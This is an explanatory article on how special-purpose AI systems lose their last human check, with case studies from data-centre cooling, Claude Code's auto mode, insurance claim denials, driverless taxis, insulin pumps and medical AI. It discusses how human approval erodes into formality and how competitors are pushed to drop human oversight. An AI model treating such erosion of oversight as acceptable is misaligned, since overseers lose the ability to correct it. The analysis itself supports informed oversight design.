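# Removing the human from sense-determine-act loops: how special-purpose AI systems become fully autonomous, and what follows

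## What is a sense-determine-act loop, and where is the human in it?

A sense-determine-act loop, or control loop, is a repeated cycle in which a system gathers data about its surroundings (sensing), chooses what to do (determining), does it (acting) and then measures the result. Thermostats and autopilots run such loops, and so do people when they steer a car or adjust the water in a shower. In many modern systems, a machine senses and determines, then waits for a person. For example, software scores a loan application and a bank officer approves it, or a camera system marks a vehicle as a possible target and a soldier decides whether to fire. A human link is a step that cannot proceed until a person supplies information, a decision or an action. Once the last human link is removed, the system is fully autonomous in that task. Full autonomy doesn't require general intelligence. Special-purpose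 systems, or narrow AI, are built for one task or a narrow family of tasks, and some have run without human links for decades.

### The three steps in a thermostat, a loan and an armed drone

An office manager wants the temperature kept within two degrees of 20°C. A sensor reads 17°C. The thermostat compares the reading with the lower limit of 18°C and switches the heating on, and the radiators warm the room. The next reading reflects that heat, and once the room is warm enough, the thermostat switches the heating off. Machines do the sensing, determining and acting, while the manager's part was to choose the target temperature beforehand.

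A loan decision has the same steps, but people and machines divide the work differently. The OECD's explanatory page *How artificial intelligence works* divides an AI system into sensors, which collect data, an operational logic, which turns the data into recommendations, predictions or decisions, and actuators, which change something in the world. It says that sensors and actuators can be machines or people. Its example is a credit-scoring system that takes in borrower data from machines and rules from people, and produces a score. Machines therefore do most of the sensing, and they do the determining as far as the score. In the traditional arrangement, a loan officer then reads the score and approves or refuses the loan, which releases or withholds the money. She is the human in the loop, and the application waits until she acts. The bank learns only over months or years whether the borrower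 repays, and someone there may then change the rules.

An armed drone's loop is harder to divide into sensing, determining and acting, because an attack consists of many small tasks. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, list finding, tracking and identifying possible targets, ranking them, selecting the one to attack, aiming, timing the shot, steering the munition to the target and detonating it. The drones they had in mind carry cameras, and software may help to track what the cameras pick up. A crew on the ground flies the aircraft, selects the target and gives the order to fire. A homing missile then steers itself, and some munitions cannot be recalled. The human decision therefore comes in the middle of the loop, with machines doing some of the work before and after it.

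The missile is also an example of one loop running inside another. On its way down, it repeatedly measures its error and corrects its course with no person involved, but it does so as part of an attack that a person ordered. Whether there is a human "in the loop" depends on which loop the speaker means, and not specifying which causes a good deal of confusion.

### Two meanings of "closing the loop"

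Control engineers talked about loops long before anyone worried about removing people from them. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, calls a system open-loop if its controller does not use a measurement of the output it is controlling. If the controller uses that measurement to compute its next action, the system is closed-loop, or a feedback system. A simple toaster is open-loop because it heats for a set time whatever the colour of the bread. A driver and a car form a closed loop because the driver watches the speedometer and presses the pedal harder when a hill slows the car.

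The engineers' definition of a closed loop applies whether the controller is a person or a machine, so drivers and their cars have formed closed loops since the first motor cars. A self-driving car differs in that no person is part of the loop. When a bank or an army talks of closing the loop, it usually means removing the last human from it, so that machines run the whole cycle.

Feedback and human involvement vary independently, so they need separate questions. The toaster has no feedback and, once someone has pressed the lever, no person either. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, a post on an internet forum, switches from one property to the other. It starts with the feedback definition and argues that AI systems able to change their behaviour in response to results are more dangerous than those that need a person to improve them, but ends by favouring a moratorium on autonomous systems without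 a human in the loop. The post acknowledges that no physical system is perfectly open-loop and that two open-loop parts can combine into a closed one. A commenter replied that process manufacturers have used closed-loop control with neural networks since the mid-1990s, under fixed limits on how far and how fast the controller may move each variable. Taken literally, a rule against feedback would cover a good oven but not a landmine, which measures nothing after it explodes.

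### Where the three steps come from

The division into three is old, and several fields arrived at some version of it. In 1956 the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described a regulator as the part of a system that keeps certain variables within bounds despite outside disturbances. Its sensors register the disturbance, its effectors act on the world in response, and a mapping between them determines which response follows which input. John Boyd, a US Air Force officer, gave military planners the observe-orient-decide-act loop, in which "orient" means making sense of what one has observed. In robotics the dominant method until the mid-1980s was sense-plan-act, in which the robot gathers data, builds a model of the world from them, plans a move, makes it and starts again. Sandia National Laboratories' *What is Autonomy?* describes the same continuous cycle but calls the middle stage "think".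 According to *Autonomous Systems*, a topic page from the engineers' professional body IEEE, modern designs often run the stages in parallel and let lower layers react quickly without waiting for the full plan.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most general recent version of the loop, with three functions called sensing, decision-making and intervention. The paper derives them by working backwards from a goal. To achieve a goal, a system must be able to act on its environment. It also needs some logic to select its actions, or they would rarely achieve the goal. That logic needs data about the environment, so the system must begin by sensing. A person, a device, an institution or a combination of them may perform any of the functions. A single round may include years of measurements before one decision, and that decision may be to do nothing.

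So far this is close to Ashby, as Chin and colleagues acknowledge, and for a thermostat they add little to his work. But they also define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they separate the entity that sets a goal from the system that pursues it. The thermostat is only a system, because its target comes from outside. A person can therefore leave the loop and remain in control in this sense, as the office manager does while the room stays near 20°C. The definition also means that a working loop is not enough for control. The heater must be powerful enough for a blizzard, and a thermostat that took one reading a year would be useless however well it worked that day. Ashby called this requirement requisite variety, meaning that the range of a system's responses has to match the range of disturbances it meets.

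The definition is broad enough to cover a teacher with a class or a government with an economy, but this breadth makes it less precise. The paper leaves the meaning of "reliably" to the context and whoever sets the goal, so the definition doesn't specify how many cold mornings there can be before the manager has lost control of the temperature. For a machine with a narrow task, somebody has to set that limit separately.

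### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the relation between a person and a running machine come from the debate on weapons. *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines the relation by what happens at the moment of action. With a human in the loop, the machine does part of the task, then waits for a person to act before continuing. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds without waiting, but a person can intervene and stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and the person cannot intervene.

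A supervisor who lacks the time to intervene should count as out of the loop, just like one who lacks a switch. Someone who needs ten seconds to understand an alarm is on the loop of a slow chemical process but out of the loop of a machine that finishes its work in one second. The labels describe an arrangement, so the same device can move between them. A thermostat has a potential supervisor while its owner is at home and none while she is on holiday, even though the device itself hasn't changed.

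They also apply to one task at a time. Scharre and Horowitz say it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. A self-driving car steers and brakes on its own, for example, but a passenger still chooses the destination.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) makes finer distinctions than the three labels. It splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. The two middle stages together make up "determine". Designers grade each stage separately, from low automation to high. For the choice of action, the model draws on an older ten-level scale by Sheridan and William Verplank. At the fifth level, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At the sixth, it carries out the suggestion unless the person vetoes it within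 a limited time. This change moves the person from in the loop to on it, even if the machine is no more capable.

Grading by stage explains how a system can be highly automated in most of its work and still not be autonomous. The table gives rough grades by stage for five cases.

| System and task | Sense | Determine | Act | Can it finish without a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, heating a room | High | High | High | Yes |
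| Credit scoring with a loan officer | High | High, up to a recommendation | Low: the officer approves | No |
| Remotely piloted drone, attacking a target | High | Low: the crew selects the target | High, after the crew's order | No |
| Chess program that prints its moves | Low: a person types in the opponent's move | High | Low: a person moves the piece | No |
| Landmine | High | High | High | Yes, once |

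One low entry in the row means the cycle stops until a person acts. Averaging the row would place the loan system close to the thermostat, even though every loan needs a signature.

The model describes a division of labour better than it predicts what people will do within one. Jamieson and Skraaning, two human-factors researchers, agree with a fellow critic that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions do not fit well with what observers find in real plants. According to the abstract of the 2000 paper, automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, an officer who used to read every file and now reads a score instead has a different job, even though the approval box on the form is the same.

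### Autonomy is not intelligence

The table includes the landmine and the chess program because they show that a machine's autonomy is separate from its intelligence. In a simple pressure mine, a weight on the plate trips a mechanical switch and the charge explodes. The mine senses, determines and acts only once and never measures the result, so it isn't strictly a loop, but no person is involved after it is laid. Autonomy in this sense concerns the machine's relation to a human controller, and Scharre and Horowitz conclude that it is "not about the intelligence of the machine". They treat the machine's complexity and the kind of task as separate from autonomy and from each other. A toaster and a mine are about equally simple and equally unsupervised, and the mine is more dangerous wholly because of its task.

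Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, is the opposite case. When it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a member of IBM's team sat at the board and moved the pieces for it. Because Deep Blue chose every move itself, CNAS can still say that it plays chess on its own, though it was not autonomous in moving the pieces. The man at the board made no decisions about play, so a robot arm could have replaced him without changing the match. A chart of a process shows a human link as a box with a person in it, whether that person makes a real decision or only carries out a physical movement.

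IEEE uses the term differently. It calls a system autonomous if it pursues its assigned objective while adapting to conditions its designers did not fully foresee, and merely automatic if it falls short of that. By this standard a self-driving car may be autonomous, but a mine certainly is not. This usage is reasonable for engineers judging how hard a machine is to build. It is less helpful for judging whether anyone can still stop the machine, because a very adaptable system can wait for approval at every step, while a crude one can run unattended for years.

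"Special-purpose" means that a system handles a narrow range of tasks, though it may be very good at them. Scharre and Horowitz mention such programs with near-human or superhuman ability in chess, *Jeopardy!* and scheduling subway repairs. The term excludes general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which take instructions on almost any subject. A special-purpose system can still have such a model as a part. For example, a lender's system for deciding loans may use a language model only to read payslips. The term also excludes machines that choose their own tasks. If a bank removes the officer from its loan system, the system decides each application, but people at the bank still decide whom it wants to lend to and how many defaults it will accept.

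## How and why is the last human link removed?

Organisations often hand a task to a machine in stages. At first, a bank's software might only advise a loan officer by scoring each application, while she makes the decision and does the paperwork. Next, the software prepares each decision in full, and she approves it before it goes out. The bank may then send out every decision at five o'clock unless she objects. Later she sees only exceptions, such as applications with an unreadable payslip or a score close to the cut-off. At the last stage, nobody at the bank looks at individual applications.

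Changing from approval to objection reverses the effect of doing nothing. If the officer falls ill, every loan waits under the approval rule but goes through under the objection rule. Once she sees only exceptions, the software also determines which cases reach her. She never sees an applicant whose score is clear but mistaken, so for that applicant the loop already runs without a person.

### Google's data centres, from advice to control

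Computers in a data centre give off a great deal of heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers have to remove. In July 2016, Google announced that machine learning had cut the energy it used for cooling by 40 percent in a live test (Google, 2016). DeepMind, its AI laboratory, had trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict how efficiently a site would run. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not break the operating limits. The system only made recommendations, which operators vetted and carried out.

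Two years later Google let the system act directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the idea came from the operators. They had learned some new practices from the system's advice, such as spreading the load over more equipment, but following the advice took too much effort and supervision. In the new system, a program in the cloud reads the sensors every five minutes and predicts the effects of different combinations of actions. It picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that satisfies its safety constraints. The on-site control system checks the instructions against its own constraints, then carries them out.

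MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) described the change as a handover of control, while Gamble and Gao insist that the operators are "always in control". Both descriptions are fair, because nobody approves the individual actions, but an operator can switch the system off at any time and return the plant to its old rules. The operators moved from being in the loop to being on the loop in one step, according to Google.

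The savings before and after the handover are hard to compare. The earlier figure, 40 percent, came from a live test of the system's advice. Under autonomous control, the improvement over the historical baseline rose from 12 percent to about 30 percent in nine months, but this is an average across several sites on a different measure. Google also deliberately held the autonomous system to a narrower range of settings, giving up some savings for reliability. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that such figures are not always comparable. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) recounts criticism of the 40 percent claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. A better-documented result is the 17.9 percent cost reduction that Lazic and colleagues achieved at Google's data centres in 2018 with a more conventional planning method.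 The handover itself is therefore much better established than its effect on the electricity bill, though it clearly saved the operators work.

### What the final step requires

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller account of how the system works. DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, a building-controls supplier, adapted the data-centre method to a university's chiller plant and to a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

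The program first needed an interface to the equipment. The building's control system already took setpoints, or target values, from a rule-based controller, and Trane modified it to accept them from an outside program as well. The new program therefore changes only the targets, and the older control loops still move the valves to meet them.

It also needed a measure of its own confidence. Ten neural networks of the same design, with different random starting points, make each prediction. Where they disagree, the program treats the prediction as uncertain. For an upper limit *u*, it keeps a possible action only if

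μ + σ ≤ *u*,

where μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F and the average prediction is 44°F. With a spread of 0.5 the sum is 44.5, and the action stays on the list. With a spread of 2 the sum is 46 and the program discards the action, although its best guess is the same. In 5 percent of its decisions the program does something bolder and favours promising actions about which it is unsure, in order to learn from them. It does this in a working building, which is tolerable only because of the limits.

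Of the 83 limits, 59 applied to the program's commands and 24 to the resulting conditions. Engineers can guarantee a limit on commands by, for example, preventing the program from ever setting a chiller above 52°F. But they can only forecast whether conditions will stay within their limits, because the water temperature 15 minutes from now also depends on the weather and on how many people are in the building.

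Finally, the plant needed a fallback, so it kept its old rule-based controller. The controller runs the plant until an operator flips a switch to hand control to the program. It takes over again if the program breaks a constraint by more than a set tolerance or finds no permitted action. Staff at either company can also turn the program off. The controller doesn't lose skill when it isn't used, but an organisation that relies on a person as the fallback has to keep that person in practice. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) raises this concern about data-centre staff.

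### Why this is mostly integration work

None of these parts required a scientific discovery, but they took a lot of work. Luo and colleagues found no suitable off-the-shelf algorithm and made substantial changes to a simple one. The facility managers could tell at a glance whether a situation was unacceptable, but they had never had to write down every condition in advance. Some of the resulting rules conflicted and left the program with no permitted action. Sensors stuck at one value or reported physically impossible temperatures. The old controller had varied its settings so little that the networks at first learned almost nothing about what the settings did. The team wrote tests based on a few dozen known relationships (for instance, running too many chillers at low load wastes energy) and used a hand-written rule to set the number of chillers.

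An operator who carries out advice supplies much of this knowledge unasked, for example by ignoring a broken sensor or skipping a silly recommendation. To remove her, somebody has to find out what she was doing and write it down, which can be slow even when the techniques are old. The programs saved 9 and 13 percent of the energy in trials of three months each, and a checklist from the first site made data cleaning much quicker at the second. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rightly treats this as evidence from two field trials, not from a broad, lasting rollout.

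Owners must also be willing to remove the human. IEEE Spectrum reports that in an Uptime Institute survey of more than 600 data-centre operators, one in three would trust AI to control equipment and only 14 percent would trust it to change equipment configurations. Confidence can also fall over time. Techstrong IT reports that the share who believe AI improves a facility's efficiency fell from 58 to 52 percent in the 2026 survey.

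General-purpose models have removed a different obstacle. Automating the "determine" step used to require a model built for the task, usually from a long record of past cases. In 2025 and 2026, a developer can often write instructions for a general-purpose model instead. Adobe's merchandising team, for example, has to keep website prices and promotions correct in more than 90 countries and 30 languages. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the team built a loop that makes and checks those pages with Claude Code, a programming tool that runs on Anthropic's general-purpose models. The model works without step-by-step approval, but engineers review the finished changes, so a human link remains at the end.

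A system built this way still needs limits and a fallback. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to prompting the user for approval. This is the exceptions stage, with a general-purpose model in place of the loan software.

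### Removal by decision and removal by erosion

Google decided to remove its operators from individual actions, and it set limits and kept a fallback. The human role can also shrink gradually while the official procedure stays the same, until approval is only a formality.

Ten reviewers who spend two minutes on each case can handle 300 cases an hour. If new software raises the flow to 3,000 cases an hour and the rules still require a person to approve every one, each reviewer has 12 seconds per case. In general, *n* reviewers facing *c* cases an hour have 3,600*n*/*c* seconds for each. Keeping the two minutes would take 100 reviewers, and keeping both the two minutes and the ten reviewers would leave 2,700 cases unreviewed every hour. A manager who accepts neither has cut each review to 12 seconds without deciding to. Chin and colleagues describe the general problem as a system that could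 deal with any one of many small disturbances but not with all of them at once.

Doctors at the American insurer Cigna refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal records that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained. Software compared each diagnosis with a list of accepted tests and treatments, and the doctors signed denials for the mismatches in batches. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 cases take 100 hours, while at two minutes each they would take 10,000 hours. Two minutes is half of Cigna's target for a request for advance approval, and some of its doctors complained that they couldn't do the job well even in four minutes, according to an article republished by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group. Cigna (2023) replied that the process uses simple code-matching software and not AI, that it speeds up payment,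 and that it denies nobody care because it runs after treatment. It also told ProPublica that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them.

If the records are right, Cigna removed the human link deliberately. Former executives described a system designed from the start for bulk refusals, with the doctor's signature kept because many states require a doctor's review. Claude Code is a better example of gradual erosion. By default, the tool asked permission for each command, and users approved 97 percent of the requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of its command-line version had written standing rules to let commands through, most of them broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem approval fatigue. In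 August 2026, after this erosion, the company made the automated check the default for new sessions on several plans.

A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because most commands are harmless. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented to them. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* also reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt more often, which suggests that some of them moved from in the loop to on the loop. Still, when human control erodes instead of being removed by an open decision, nobody designs an operating envelope or a fallback for the machine, because on paper the person is still the safeguard.

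### When the pressures are good reasons

The most familiar reason for removing a person is reaction time, since a correct action can fail if it comes too late. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief applies this to Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, which attacks incoming drones without a person approving each interception. During a mass attack, waiting for approvals could lead to deaths. The argument is good when harm arrives faster than a person can respond and the machine's permitted response is narrow, but it doesn't cover parts of the action that can wait. A card issuer may need to block a suspicious payment within a second, but it can spend a day deciding whether to close the customer's account. Google's loop didn't require fast reactions either. Five minutes is long enough for a person to approve a change, though few people would want to do it 288 times a day.

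A high volume of cases justifies automation if the cases are alike, the mistakes are small and somebody can correct them afterwards. However, automation often creates the volume that seems to require it. Cigna used to pay many cheap claims without review because checking them cost more than paying. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list of procedures it checked automatically, and estimated that it would then refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying. An insurer could instead automate only approvals, and refuse no more claims than its doctors have time to read. Military target detection may create volume in the same way. Avengers, a Ukrainian platform, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week for people to validate, or about one every 50 seconds, day and night.

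When communications fail, a machine cannot ask for approval. Whether it should carry on alone depends on whether it can stop safely. A data centre that loses its connection to the cloud can go back to its local rules. A spacecraft landing on Mars cannot pause for the minutes a radio signal takes to arrive from Earth, so it has to land itself. Drones cut off by jamming are a harder case, since many could abandon the attack. If jamming switches a weapon to autonomous attack, the enemy also gains some influence over when the weapon acts without a human.

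Saving labour is a good reason to remove the human when the work is routine and the organisation that saves the money also pays for the mistakes. If Google's system overheats a server, Google bears the loss. Cigna, however, saved money when it wrongly refused a claim and the patient didn't appeal. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a refusal in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, and the company expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal against one of the quick refusals. One patient who did appeal, a doctor named Nick van Terheyden, had to wait seven months after a $350 blood test for an outside reviewer to find that the test was justified.

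Better measured performance should be the least controversial reason to remove the human, provided that the machine is compared with a realistic alternative. Luo and colleagues alternated their program with the old controller day by day, adjusted for weather and load, and tuned the old controller beforehand to make the comparison fair. Anthropic's evidence is more mixed. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, people stopped 13.6 percent of dangerous commands and the automated check stopped 89 percent. But the company was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. A person clicking through prompt after prompt is also a low standard for comparison. The 39 percent rejection rate for plans suggests that people review better when they see fewer and larger decisions, so poor review may be a reason to redesign the human's job before eliminating it. Anthropic still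 recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

### The rival that does not wait

The remaining pressure comes from competitors. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British defence officials are considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets. One told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop." Firms can make the same argument about a competitor that answers customers faster or employs fewer reviewers.

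A game with two players, A and B, makes the argument precise. Each player either keeps the human link or removes it. If both keep it, each gets a payoff of 3, where higher is better. If only one removes it, that player gains 2 from being faster, and the other loses 2. If both remove it, neither is faster. Each player that removes the link also loses 1 from accidents that a person would have prevented.

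| | B keeps the link | B removes the link |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the link** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A removes the link** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by removing the link whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps its link, and 2 instead of 1 if B removes it. The same holds for B, so both remove the link and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they started with. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of individually sensible choices with a bad joint result.

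Removing the human link is the better choice whatever the rival does, but only if accidents harm a player less than being faster helps it and less than being slower hurts it. If the harm from accidents rises from 1 to 3, keeping the link becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, and a player can let its rival move faster and have the accidents.

In an intermediate case, the fear is self-fulfilling. If the loss from an accident stays at 1 and the loss from being slower stays at 2, but being faster gains a player only 0.5, then removing the link against a rival that keeps it yields 2.5, which is less than the 3 from keeping it. Against a rival that removes it, removal still yields 2, compared with 1 for keeping it. Each player therefore does best by matching the other, so a false rumour that the rival has automated could be enough to make both automate. Inspections and credible promises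 would help here, whereas in the original game a promise alone would not, because each player would gain by breaking it.

Outside rules can also change the original game. A penalty of more than 1 for removing the link makes keeping it the better choice whatever the other player does. Playing the game repeatedly may have the same effect without a regulator. If each player keeps the link only as long as the other does, a player that removes it gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round. Keeping the link is then worthwhile if the players value each round at least half as much as the one before it. But each player must be able to see what the other has done, and a human link is hard to inspect from outside. The same drone can run with the approval step on or off, and an organisation chart doesn't show whether a review is real or nominal.

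The players in this game count only their own losses. If accidents mostly hurt bystanders, they do the players little harm, and the game may predict the players' behaviour well, but this gives the bystanders no reason to accept the result. An army or a firm can also remove the human from some tasks and not others. The British official was predicting the adversary's move. That prediction supports removing the human from tasks in which a slower response would do more harm than the accidents, such as shooting down incoming drones, but not from choosing the target of a strike planned a day ahead.

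## Which civilian loops already run without a human, and how well?

Driverless taxis, insulin pumps and a camera system that diagnoses an eye disease act without a person approving individual decisions. A fourth system, which renews prescriptions in Utah, is meant to do the same, but at last report doctors were still approving every renewal. The four differ considerably in how much work they leave to people and in the quality of the evidence for them.

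### Driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas in February 2026. Its cars sense the road with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Many times a second, software predicts where other road users will go and chooses a path, and the car steers and brakes to follow it.

People still help when the software's confidence is low. For example, a car that meets a blocked lane can send a question to a remote assistant, who looks at the camera images and answers or suggests a route. Waymo says that the assistants don't steer and that the software can reject their suggestions. The company told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars. With one assistant for about every 43 cars, nobody is supervising the ordinary driving, but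 a human is still part of the loop while a car waits for an answer.

This link failed to keep up in December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But some cars requested confirmation first, and so many requests came in at once that the answers were late and cars stood still in traffic.

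The main peer-reviewed safety comparison is by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports it must file with the federal road-safety regulator, and estimated human crash rates from police data for similar vehicles and roads in the same cities. The driverless cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused any injury, a suspected serious injury or an airbag deployment. For injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, the rate was 96 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 87 to 99 percent.

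The researchers work for Waymo, though the crash reports are public. They had to estimate how many human crashes never reach the police. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024) avoided that problem by using insurance claims from the reinsurer Swiss Re. It found that over 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers, although the injury figure rests on only two claims against Waymo. Both comparisons are with human drivers in general, including drunk and exhausted ones, so neither shows that the cars are safer than a sober professional.

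Neither study can show whether Waymo's cars reduce road deaths. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so average driving would lead to about 0.7 deaths in 56.7 million miles, and a record of none would prove little. Crash counts also miss dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. For example, Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Still, on the evidence so far, I would be surprised if the large reduction in injury crashes turned out to be an artefact.

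The best-known failure involved a taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and, as designed for such cases, pulled the car over out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

The car's intended safe response, pulling over, was safe only if the car had correctly sensed what had happened. A human driver who had just hit someone would probably have got out to look. Cruise recalled the software to make its cars stay put after a similar collision. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the collision, partly because, regulators said, the company had not told them about the dragging. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with the federal regulator.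 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Too little insulin causes damage over years, while too much can make a person lose consciousness within hours. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin estimates glucose every five minutes, a controller calculates the dose, and a pump delivers it.

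Control-IQ, a controller made by Tandem Diabetes Care, predicts glucose half an hour ahead. In its standard mode, it reduces the background flow of insulin if the prediction is below 112.5 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), stops it below 70, and increases it above 160. If the prediction exceeds 180, it can also give an extra dose, at most once an hour, equal to 60 percent of the amount that would bring glucose down to 110. The dose is partial because insulin can't be removed once it has been given. For example, if the prediction is 210 and one unit of insulin lowers the patient's glucose by 50, the full correction would be (210 − 110) / 50 = 2 units, so the controller gives 1.2.

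The user still has to announce meals by entering the amount of carbohydrate and confirming a dose. Injected insulin takes an hour or so to reach its full effect, while glucose from food can rise sooner. A controller that responded only once glucose rose would be late. If its designers made up for this delay with a stronger reaction, or higher gain, much of the insulin would still be working after the meal had been absorbed. Users of a newer device, the iLet, still have to announce meals, but they only enter whether a meal is usual for them, larger or smaller, which is much easier than counting carbohydrates.

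Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) tested Control-IQ, an automated insulin delivery system, in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. They assigned 112 people to the automated system and 56 to an insulin pump and glucose sensor without it. The automated group's time with glucose in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL rose from 61 to 71 percent, while the control group's stayed at 59 percent. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. The automated group also spent slightly less time with low glucose.

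This trial provides the cleanest evidence of the four cases because both groups had sensors and pumps, which isolated the effect of letting the machine choose the dose. Participants knew which group they were in, but expectation alone is unlikely to change a sensor's glucose readings. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose. One person in the automated group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, after the set that carries insulin from the pump into the body failed. Users still have to respond to alarms and carry a backup because automated dosing can't help if the insulin isn't delivered.

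### A diagnosis without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina long before the patient notices. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to detect this disease without a clinician interpreting the images. A staff member at an ordinary doctor's office photographs both eyes, and the software checks whether the pictures are good enough. If they are, it either reports more than mild disease and says to refer the patient to an eye specialist, or says to test the patient again in 12 months.

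*Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten sites. For 819 of them, the researchers could compare the software's result with a diagnosis that a specialist reading centre made from more detailed images. The software flagged 87.2 percent of the people who had the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7 percent of those who did not (its specificity). Both figures exceeded the targets the researchers had set beforehand, 85 and 82.5 percent.

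Roughly 24 percent of the participants had the disease, so about 240 of 1,000 similar patients would have it. At the accuracy reported above, the software would flag 209 of them and miss 31. It would also flag about 71 of the 760 patients without the disease, so one referral in four would send a patient to an unnecessary appointment. The 31 missed patients could be diagnosed a year late, though many of them would otherwise have had no eye examination.

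The loop ends in a referral because the software determines only whether the disease is past a threshold. To treat it, a specialist has to assess how severe it is, where the damage is and whether the patient needs injections, laser treatment or just closer monitoring. Laser burns on the retina are also permanent, whereas a specialist can correct a mistaken referral at the next appointment.

An AI that stops at diagnosis leaves the most important step, seeing a specialist, to the patient. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Increases Screening and Follow-up for Diabetic Retinopathy in Youth* (Wolf et al., 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 164 young people to an immediate AI examination or an ordinary referral for an eye examination. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination, compared with 22 percent of the referral group. But only 16 of the 25 people the AI flagged then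 saw an eye specialist.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In an experiment, Utah agreed to let a chatbot made by Doctronic renew prescriptions, a task that the law reserves for licensed clinicians. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can waive rules for companies testing AI, published the terms in *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label or bottle. The system checks a national database of pharmacy records, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in her health. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, it sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

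Under the agreement, doctors withdraw in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each renewal after it goes out. From then on, doctors review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. In all three phases, pharmacists can send any renewal back to a doctor, and patients can ask for a doctor. Public accounts of these phases differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that only 10 percent of cases are checked in the second phase.

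In the first phase, the doctor is in the loop. In the second, she is at best on the loop, because a patient may have taken some of the pills before she reviews the renewal, though a prompt review can still stop most of a 90-day supply. In the third, doctors see at most one renewal in ten.

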